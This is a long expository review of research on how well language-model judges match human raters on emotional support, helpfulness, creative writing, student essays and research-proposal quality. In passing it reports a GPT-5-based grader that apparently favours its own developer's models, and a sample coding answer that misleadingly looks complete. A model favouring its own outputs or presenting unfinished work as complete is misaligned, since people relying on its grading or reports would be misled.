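Most of these studies compare model judges with people who read a conversation they took no part in. One of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used also has ratings from the people who had asked for support. They described a situation in their own lives, read a reply and reported, among other things, whether it made them feel understood, validated or cared for.

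Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with people's own reports of how a reply made them feel at a median kappa of 0.33. The experts' ratings agreed with those reports at only 0.11, even though the experts agreed fairly well with one another. The judge's ratings were much closer to the experts' than to the crowdworkers', so the judge may also be poor at predicting how people feel, although the paper does not report its agreement with the people themselves.

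The crowdworkers' advantage may be partly artificial, because they and the people seeking support both gave generous scores. This raises kappa even if the two groups do not agree on which replies were better. People may also give high ratings out of politeness to someone who tried to help.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a language model could predict how empathetic users found a chatbot. In the study, 109 office workers rated the chatbot's empathy during their own conversations with it, and the model tried to predict their ratings from the conversations. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the real ratings. Giving the model more of the conversational context helped considerably, but users' explanations often referred to expectations they had never expressed in the chat. Only the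 user rated each conversation, so there is no human benchmark to show how much better a judge could do.

Researchers can ask readers how a reply made them feel instead of having a model judge predict it. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, asked participants how heard they felt after reading different replies. Model replies scored 5.43 on average, compared with 4.15 for replies from human experts and 4.39 for replies from other people. These ratings are direct evidence of how readers felt, which no judge's score can provide. But they do not show whether a reply was good for the reader, since a reply that endorses a mistaken grievance may also make someone feel heard.

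## Helpfulness

People may call an AI system's answer helpful because it does what they asked, because they like it, or because it leaves them better off. An answer can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the other two. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot: "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler. Keep it under 100 words and mention that I've reported it twice." The table shows how three different letters might turn out.

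| Letter | Follows the instruction | Tenant's first reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words, mentions both reports, asks for a repair "when convenient" | yes | finds it feeble | the landlord ignores it |
| 90 words, calls the landlord a crook, leaves out the earlier reports | no | loves it | the landlord stops replying |
| 170 words, lists both reports, sets a deadline | no | finds it tedious | an engineer comes on Thursday |

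When a tenant asks for a letter to get a landlord to fix the boiler, a model judge that sees only the request and the candidate letters can check whether each one follows the instruction. GPT-4o did well at this in JUDGE-BENCH, though less well when the bad answers were designed to fool a judge. The judge has to guess how the tenant will react to a letter, because that depends on the tenant's taste. The result depends on the landlord, so the judge can predict that insults will backfire, but only the tenant can report whether the boiler got fixed.

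### Agreement with people's preferences

The claim that model judges match human preferences goes back to the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. Norman and colleagues trace the practice of model judging to that study. The study measured only preferences, so it does not show that anyone who followed the preferred advice did better.

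Agreement on preferences can't be high when people want different things. Suppose 60% of the people who ask how to descale a kettle prefer a two-line answer and 40% prefer a full explanation. Two of these people picked at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge with no information about the individual user can do no better than always pick the two-line answer, which matches the preference of 60% of them.

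A more capable model cannot beat that figure without knowing more about the user, because the remaining 40% have not made a mistake. If someone writes "just tell me what to do", they have stated their preference as an instruction, and the judge can check whether the answer follows it.

### When more than one rating is right

One person can also find two ratings reasonable. The tenant's first letter meets the request but probably won't get the boiler fixed. Two raters who agree on both points may still give different answers if they have to choose between "helpful" and "unhelpful".

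*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this problem, called rating indeterminacy, affects tests of model judges. It compares forced choice, where the rater picks a single label, with response sets, where the rater picks every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate the first letter, and two judges each rate it 100 times. The people who find both labels reasonable all choose "unhelpful" when forced to pick one, while judge A always chooses "helpful" when it would accept either label.

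| | Only "helpful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "unhelpful" is reasonable | Forced choice of "helpful" | "Helpful" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A assesses the letter as people do, but a test based on forced choices would select judge B, because judge B's 40% matches the people's. If a company wanted to block only letters that most people could not reasonably call helpful, judge A would correctly let this one through and judge B would block it.

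The forced choices alone are not enough to detect this mistake. People's answers would split 40/60 even if none of them had been unsure, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets cannot generally be inferred from such data.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests how the selection method affects judge performance across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task, while response sets ranked Mistral Small first.

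The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers had real response sets only from the models. People had made forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other. The problem is real, since the models differed in how they resolved doubt, but 31% is the worst case under those assumptions.

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when in doubt, for example by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If forced-choice labels already exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information about the response sets.

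### Experts and ordinary users

Ordinary users may like advice that an expert would reject. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. In each field, ten experts (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the answers too, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to act as an expert.

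| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

The judge predicted experts' preferences only slightly better than chance, which is about 50% with two answers to choose from. It predicted lay people's preferences much better. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which is one question out of 25, so the expert prompt may have changed the result on only one question in each field.

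The explanations show the kinds of problems GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone which condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer to someone with diabetes should have stressed the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

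GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer judges may recognise more of these mistakes. The experts' choices are probably a better guide than the lay people's to what would benefit a client, but they are still predictions, since no client followed the advice.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared an automated grader with experts on longer professional work. The tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Experts from each task's occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI system and a human professional, taking more than an hour per comparison. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, made the same comparisons.

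A verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work is better. The agreement between two verdicts H and A is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

If one grader answers "better" and another answers "tie", that counts as 50% agreement. The automated grader's average agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would average 50%, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16. The 5-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

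The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. Stronger models' work is also harder to tell from a professional's, and experts agreed less with one another on it. But this difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the grader came closest to matching the rate at which experts agreed with one another on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test.

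The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python and struggled with sounds other than speech. They still recommend expert comparison as the main method. An expert who has studied two pieces of work for an hour can judge their value better than a user relying on a first impression, although GDPval did not test what happened when anyone used the work.

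### Grading with experts' rubrics

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and have the judge check for it. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each one. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. An answer that earns 12 of 20 possible points but makes the warfarin mistake scores (12 − 8) / 20 = 0.2.

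The judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated HealthBench's check of its grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. The check used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A perfect grader scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 if the labels are evenly split. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

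Several later benchmarks use the same approach. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan and tests graders on 52 cases from the English original. *PRBench* (2025) uses rubrics that experts wrote for difficult professional questions, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) applies rubrics to financial research reports.

| What the judge graded | Measure | Judge and experts | Between experts |
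|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 3,000 examples | macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | macro-F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Professional questions (o4-mini as judge) | kappa | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| Financial reports (three judges from late 2025 and 2026) | kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |

In each row, the judges agree with the experts about as much as the experts agree with one another. Small leads mean little, since the judge leads in one HealthBench row and the experts lead in the other. On the professional questions, o4-mini scored higher than the experts on kappa but slightly lower on macro-F1 (0.801 against 0.813).

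Experts using the same rubric can score the same answer quite differently. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on individual criteria with a kappa of 0.512. When a program added up their verdicts, their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. A model judge as good as a physician would therefore be far from precise on a single answer.

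Judges do better on medical tasks that leave less to interpretation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information from documents, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex ones such as diagnosis, where physicians also disagreed. In 13 studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values came mostly from open-ended counselling and clinical texts graded on several qualities at once.

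Rubrics also have gaps, which experts may fill in different ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers. Where the rules specified how to mark an answer, all 29 raters agreed well (alpha 0.75). Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and nearly all the models agreed with the majority. Anyone who picks a judge for its agreement with such a panel will adopt the majority's reading, and may not notice that there was another.

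### From grading to writing criteria

Experts write a rubric once, but someone has to apply it to every new answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, tested graders on 250 cases with 30 criteria each and answers from 11 models, which makes 7,500 criteria and 82,500 grading decisions. A twelfth model would add 7,500 decisions and no new criteria. The benchmark's judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, so it could take over most of the grading.

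People still need to grade a sample to check the judge. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, three experts scored 50 items at a total cost of about $221. Scores from the judge, Qwen3.6 27B, matched theirs on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

Models are much worse at writing the criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. The best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from general criteria chosen by people.

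One of its examples is a programming request that was not feasible as stated. The human rubric required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric contained routine checks, such as whether the code used particular libraries. The human rubric failed an answer that misleadingly looked complete and passed an honest partial solution. The model's rubric reversed both verdicts, so the judge could have applied it perfectly and still approved the wrong answer.

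Expert examples help a model write scoring rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) showed a model human rubrics for similar questions before it wrote a new one. The resulting scores were closer to those from human rubrics than the scores from other methods were, but the rank correlation across all the methods was only 0.331 to 0.545.

In *FrontierFinance*, a detailed rubric brought the judge's scores much closer to the experts' scores. But someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the judge without a rubric, so a better prompt alone might have achieved part of the gain.

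The wording of criteria needs testing as well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper with a similar title, found that a simple predictor could forecast a judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. This could mean that some wordings bias the judge towards a particular verdict. But some criteria are also easier to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable.

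Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree makes grading more consistent. *FinResearchBench II* keeps only criteria on which three models all agree, and their verdicts usually matched the experts'. But the discarded criteria may include the ones that most need an expert, such as whether a report's argument is persuasive.

Rubrics also miss harms their writers did not foresee. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Where physicians had listed a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained such a claim. A dangerous claim that no physician had thought of would not have lowered a summary's score, so someone with medical knowledge still has to read some of the summaries.

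### Why matching averages is not enough

A judge's average score can match people's even if the judge is wrong about most individual answers. Suppose people score four answers 5, 5, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, and a judge scores them 2, 2, 5 and 5. Both averages are 3.5, but the judge gave its lower scores to the two answers people found more helpful.

The check of the judge in MTMCS-Bench, the set of paired conversations that differ only in the user's intentions, does not rule out this possibility. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score replies from 1 to 5, for helpfulness when the user's intentions were harmless and for safety awareness when they were harmful. People scored a random sample of 50 cases with the same rubric. The table shows the average scores for replies by GPT-4.1.

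| Type of conversation | Score | Judge's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent becomes clear at the end | helpfulness | 3.55 | 3.58 |
| Intent becomes clear at the end | safety awareness | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Intent is clear from the start | helpfulness | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Intent is clear from the start | safety awareness | 3.01 | 3.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from these small differences that the judge is well aligned with people. The averages show that the judge was neither much too generous nor much too strict on this sample. But the paper does not report agreement on individual replies, so it is unclear whether the judge gave high scores to the same replies as people did.

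The averages also don't show that the judge can rank models, since they cover only one, GPT-4.1. A judge that gave every reply about 3.5 for helpfulness would come close to people's average for that model but would be useless for comparing it with others. Liu and colleagues also had the judge score the same replies three times and found almost identical averages, but this is evidence only of consistency.

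*RubricRAG* shows that two sets of scores can have similar averages but agree less well on individual questions. Its best model-written rubrics produced an average score within 5% of that from human rubrics, but the correlation on individual questions was at most 0.545. In MTMCS-Bench, the 50 cases people had already scored would have been enough for a first estimate of agreement on individual replies.

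## Creativity and literary quality

Researchers in several fields have settled on two criteria for creativity, novelty and value. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applies them to short stories. A page of random words is novel but has no value, while a well-made ghost story whose narrator turns out to be dead may be enjoyable but is hardly novel.

Competent writing can be entirely unoriginal. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave a text 3 if it was original and engaging, 2 if it was well structured but predictable, 1 if it followed a rigid template and 0 if it was badly flawed or off topic. A judge that recognises only good sentences and a clear plot can tell a 0 from a 2, but not a 2 from a 3.

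### Novelty depends on other texts

Nobody can tell from a story alone whether it is new, because that depends on what other people have written. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked experts how they recognised machine-written stories. One mentioned "tendrils" and "inky darkness", which would be unremarkable in a single story but kept turning up in story after story. A model judge may know from its training which phrases are common, but if it reads one story at a time, it can't detect that the previous ten had the same ending.

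The Creativity Index measures novelty by comparing a text with a large collection of web documents. For a length L, it finds every run of L or more words in the text that also appears in the collection, and calculates the share of the text's words outside all such runs. It adds these shares for every L from 5 to 12, so the highest possible score is 8.

Suppose that only the first seven words of the sentence "It was a dark and stormy night, so Gerald alphabetised his spoons" appear together in the collection. If a match must be at least L words long, then for L = 5, 6 and 7, five of the twelve words are new, a share of 5/12. For L = 8 to 12, there is no match and the share is 1. The score is the sum of these shares, 3 × 5/12 + 5 × 1 = 6.25.

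The index detects copied wording but not copied ideas, so *Cinderella* retold in fresh words would score as highly original. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and people's ratings of how creative stories were. Unpredictable wording was no better as a measure, since people rated stories slightly higher when a language model could predict their words more easily.

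### Judging stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an early test of model judges on fiction. They took 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts, including creative writing lecturers and literary agents, then assessed the stories, with three experts reading each one. They used the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts a well-known test of human creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned.

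The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed 9% to 30%. The experts agreed with each other on individual tests with a kappa of 0.41, and their counts of how many tests a story passed correlated at 0.69. The same three models then judged the stories using the tests. Their average kappas with the experts' majority verdict were 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01.

These scores are surprisingly low given how different the two groups of stories were. Based on the pass rates, a judge that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed every machine-written one would have had a kappa of about 0.5. The models evidently could not make even this rough distinction.

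Later benchmarks ask which story is better, which is a simpler task than answering 14 questions. They also compare general-purpose judges with reward models, which researchers train on examples of people's choices. Many reward models give each story a score r and predict the probability that a reader will prefer story A to story B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a reader will prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make readers' actual choices more probable.

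Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built the newest of the three benchmarks in the table.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of labels | Best general-purpose judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | better of two Reddit stories | upvotes | 73% | 78% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | better of two machine-written texts | trained annotators | 69% | 82% |
| Xia and colleagues | best of four stories | votes of four models, checked by people | 66% | 75% |

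Guessing would score 50% on the first two and 25% on the third, so the percentages are not comparable between rows.

Fein and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs of stories that people had written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum. They counted the story with more upvotes as better. They kept only pairs in which that story had been posted later, so that it had not had more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the winner was the longer story about half the time.

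Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best general-purpose judge, and small open models scored 58% to 66%. A reward model based on Llama 8B and trained on 43,827 older pairs did better than all of them. But upvotes also reflect luck and the tastes of Reddit's users, so the researchers tested the reward model on new stories too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. Claude did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model learned carried over to new stories, but 57% is a weak result for a choice between its best and worst of 64.

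Ying and colleagues tried to compare texts on creative quality alone. Twenty models wrote the texts, and the researchers discarded any with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest, and the researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. A single annotator would therefore match the final label at least two-thirds of the time.

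The 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9% over 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Ying and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but some judges did much better than others. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, far above what guessing would produce on 1,200 pairs, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%.

The paper also contrasts 52.7% for ordinary reward models with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first. But 81.8% is the English score of the best of three such models, which average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Two of the ordinary models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so one set is probably a copying error. It is also doubtful that reasoning explains the advantage, because general-purpose judges that reasoned did no better than those that didn't, and training a reward model to reason lowered its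 accuracy on the Reddit stories from 78% to 72%.

Xia and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the best of four stories. Four models ranked most of the stories and people checked the result, but where the models strongly disagreed, people did the ranking. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, and a reward model trained on about 100,000 preference pairs scored 75.0%. Because most of the labels began as models' rankings, the benchmark may favour judges that rank stories in a similar way. Training on preferences does not guarantee a high score. WQRM, a reward model for writing that Chakrabarty helped to build in 2025, scored 24%, about the same as guessing.

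Tutone and colleagues asked people and one open model, acting as a judge, to rate 100 human-written Reddit stories and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story. People gave the two groups similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every model-written story a 5.

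A judge that gives every story a 5 cannot rank them. Even among the human stories, where the judge's scores varied, their rank correlation with people's scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The study used only one judge, and asking it to choose between two stories might have been more useful than asking for a score.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a more favourable result, based on 100 samples that the researchers labelled by hand. The human labellers agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. Both figures include chance agreement. People agreed less about diversity (how much stories differ from one another) than about quality. On quality, the judge fell slightly short of the human level.

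### Humour

There is less evidence on humour. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of Reddit stories and found that the winners often had a clever punchline, wordplay or an unexpected twist. A judge that misses jokes would therefore often pick the wrong story, although the study did not score humour separately.

Ying and colleagues include a "funny" category. The 14 general-purpose judges matched the annotators' choices on an average of 49% of its English pairs and 45% of its Chinese pairs, no better than guessing. The best of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 59% and 57%. The best reward model scored 73% and 68%, so the annotators' choices followed a pattern.

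The category covers fan fiction, gaming jokes, internet slang and rap culture, so a judge may fail because it does not know the subculture. The annotators also scored creativity, style and engagement, and a text can do well on all three without being funny. A direct test of humour would need to record whether readers found each text funny.

Results for some other genres come from very few texts. The percentages imply only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems and 23 pairs of English scripts. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the paper treats as a catastrophic failure, but that would be 2 right out of 11.

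### Scoring unusual ideas

Judges do better on short answers to a narrow question. In a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, the test-taker might list unusual uses for a brick. "Grind it up for pigment" is a less obvious answer than "build a wall". *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to score answers to an adapted test of this kind.

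In *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026), AI agents solve problems in a text-based game. To deal with a beehive, for example, an agent might burn a newspaper and calm the bees with the smoke. When an attempt did not immediately succeed, a model judge scored it for originality (how far the agent departed from an object's normal use), elaboration (how fully the agent explained the mechanism) and groundedness (whether the agent's reasoning justified the action). Two annotators scored 296 attempts on the same criteria.

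| Criterion | Pairwise agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Elaboration | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Originality | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Pairwise agreement seems, from its name, to be the share of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order. If so, guessing would score 0.5, and the correlations are a better guide to how closely the scores match. Park and colleagues compare the 0.84 with human agreement in an earlier study, but that level of agreement may not be the right upper limit for this task.

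These results are better than most results for stories, probably because the question gives the judge what it needs to assess novelty. A newspaper's normal use is well known, so the judge can compare the agent's idea with it. The judge also scores originality separately from whether the idea makes sense. It has only one action to consider, whereas a strange detail early in a story may seem pointless until the end.

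Even a much simpler method can work for answers about unusual uses. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which the distance in meaning between the question and the answer predicted people's creativity ratings well. They also note that GPT-4 had shown some ability to judge creative answers of under 100 words, whereas their stories averaged 1,400. The judge still does worst on originality in the table, so a narrow question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

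### Student essays

A first-year biology essay has to be accurate, organised and well supported, but it does not need to be original, and the marker has a written rubric. If novelty were the main thing model judges could not assess, they should mark such essays well.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. They tried four methods: marking each essay in a new chat, marking all of them in one chat, and first giving the model examples of human marks, either with or without the human feedback.

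The average human mark was 66.1 out of 100. Across eight combinations of model and method, the average ChatGPT mark ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher, and it was higher in seven of them. The errors on individual essays were a bigger problem than this difference, which Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) led with. The models would give about 66 to an essay that a person had given 50, and about 67 to one that a person had given 80.

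Even a perfect judge should give a somewhat narrower range of marks than the human markers did. Only one person marked each essay, so some of the lowest marks will have come from harsh markers and some of the highest from generous ones, and a perfect judge would move both towards the middle. But one extra point from the human marker raised the model's predicted mark by only 0.04 points. Unreliable human marking could explain all of that narrowing only if the human marks were almost entirely random.

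The models' marks were fairly stable. When GPT-4o marked 15 of the essays five times each, its overall marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.97, though they differed from the human marker's.

A larger study used 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Models placed 35% to 63% of the essays in the same degree band as the human markers, such as a first or a 2:1, according to ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*. The University of Cambridge, which led the study, reports that the models agreed with one another much more closely than with people. They also undervalued the best essays and overvalued the weakest. The models rewarded longer essays and more complex vocabulary and sentences, according to ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* (2026).

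Comparative judgement may avoid part of this problem, because a judge that has to choose the better of two essays cannot give both 66. Christodoulou and Wheadon's company, No More Marking, uses this method with school writing, but the favourable results mentioned earlier are the company's own, so independent tests would be more convincing. Forcing a choice also doesn't correct a judge's preference for long words.

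### Polish or divided taste?

Two common explanations for these failures are that models reward polished and familiar writing, and that the experts disagree too much for any judge to match them. If disagreement were the whole explanation, judges should do well wherever experts agree. This can be checked on the Torrance tests, where the experts agreed more on some questions than on others.

| Test | Kappa between experts | Kappa between GPT-4 and experts |
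|---|---|---|
| Original theme and content | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Rhetorical complexity, such as subtext | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Narrative ending | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Original thought, without clichés | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Understandable and coherent | 0.27 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 failed completely on the two questions where the experts agreed most. Each row covers only 48 stories and GPT-4 is an old model, but a later study supports the same conclusion. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 scale for rating the psychological depth of stories. Agreement between people's ratings on this scale had an alpha of 0.72, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average.

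On the Reddit stories, trained reward models reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose judge. This gain would have been impossible if the labels the judge got wrong were random, so readers' choices contained a pattern that it had missed.

Several results suggest that judges reward polish instead. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, people's ratings of creativity were closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's ratings were most closely linked to elaboration, or how detailed a story was, and had no link to surprise. The essay markers' preference for length and complex vocabulary fits the same pattern, although they weren't asked to assess creativity. None of these studies changed a text's polish while keeping its ideas the same, so they show an association, not a cause.

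Differences in taste still matter, especially those between experts and other readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by expert writers and by AI. The trained readers agreed with one another on writing quality at a kappa of 0.41, and the general readers at 0.08. With agreement that low, no judge could reliably predict an individual general reader's choice from the passages alone.

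When the AI worked from instructions and examples in its prompt, trained readers favoured the human passages by odds of nearly eight to one, while general readers favoured the AI's by almost two to one. A model judge that prefers polished AI prose may therefore be closer to the preferences of general readers than to those of trained readers. But it can also exaggerate that preference. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, readers found the machine-written stories about as creative as the human ones, while the judge gave every machine-written story full marks.

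## The promise of research ideas

The promise of a research idea is the expected worth of carrying it out, judged before anyone has done so. A reader can assess a finished story, but a judge of a research plan has to forecast results that do not exist yet. In its simplest form,

promise = (probability of success × value of success) − cost

Suppose two research plans cost the same. One has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and the other has an 80% chance of a result worth 4. The first plan's result has the higher expected value (5 versus 3.2). But a judge that prefers the first plan will usually look wrong afterwards, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it chose well.

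### Three substitutes for the truth

Nobody can observe expected worth directly, so tests of model judges use a substitute. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that different substitutes answer different questions.

One substitute is expert preference, where researchers read two plans and choose the better one, but they often disagree. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, in which human reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time and a model agreed with them 53.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

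Reviewers' scores are another substitute, and conferences have them for thousands of papers. But the reviewers read finished papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their scores for a good idea.

Later outcomes, such as experimental results, publication or citations, come closest to measuring an idea's actual worth. But they take a long time to arrive, and they depend on how skilfully someone carried out the idea as well as on the idea. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether leading models could predict how quickly papers gain citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation rate is a flawed measure of good research judgment.

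### TASTE: agreeing with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

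Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
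|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly after discussion. When researchers were confident, it rose by 9 points, but this could be chance, as there were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

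The discussions showed why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% of cases came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and ease. Careful reading can fix misreadings, but the differences in weighting would remain even if everyone made the same forecast.

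For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, and found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

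The filtering keeps only cases on which experts tend to agree, so the 77% figure overstates how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. Their agreement on the unfiltered pairs was close to chance, so a judge's score on those pairs would mean very little.

### How the models did

The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, and the others were all within the range that guessing could produce. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. If all 19 had guessed, there would have been a roughly even chance of at least one reaching 60%.

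Two further results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although no other model improved consistently with longer reasoning. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

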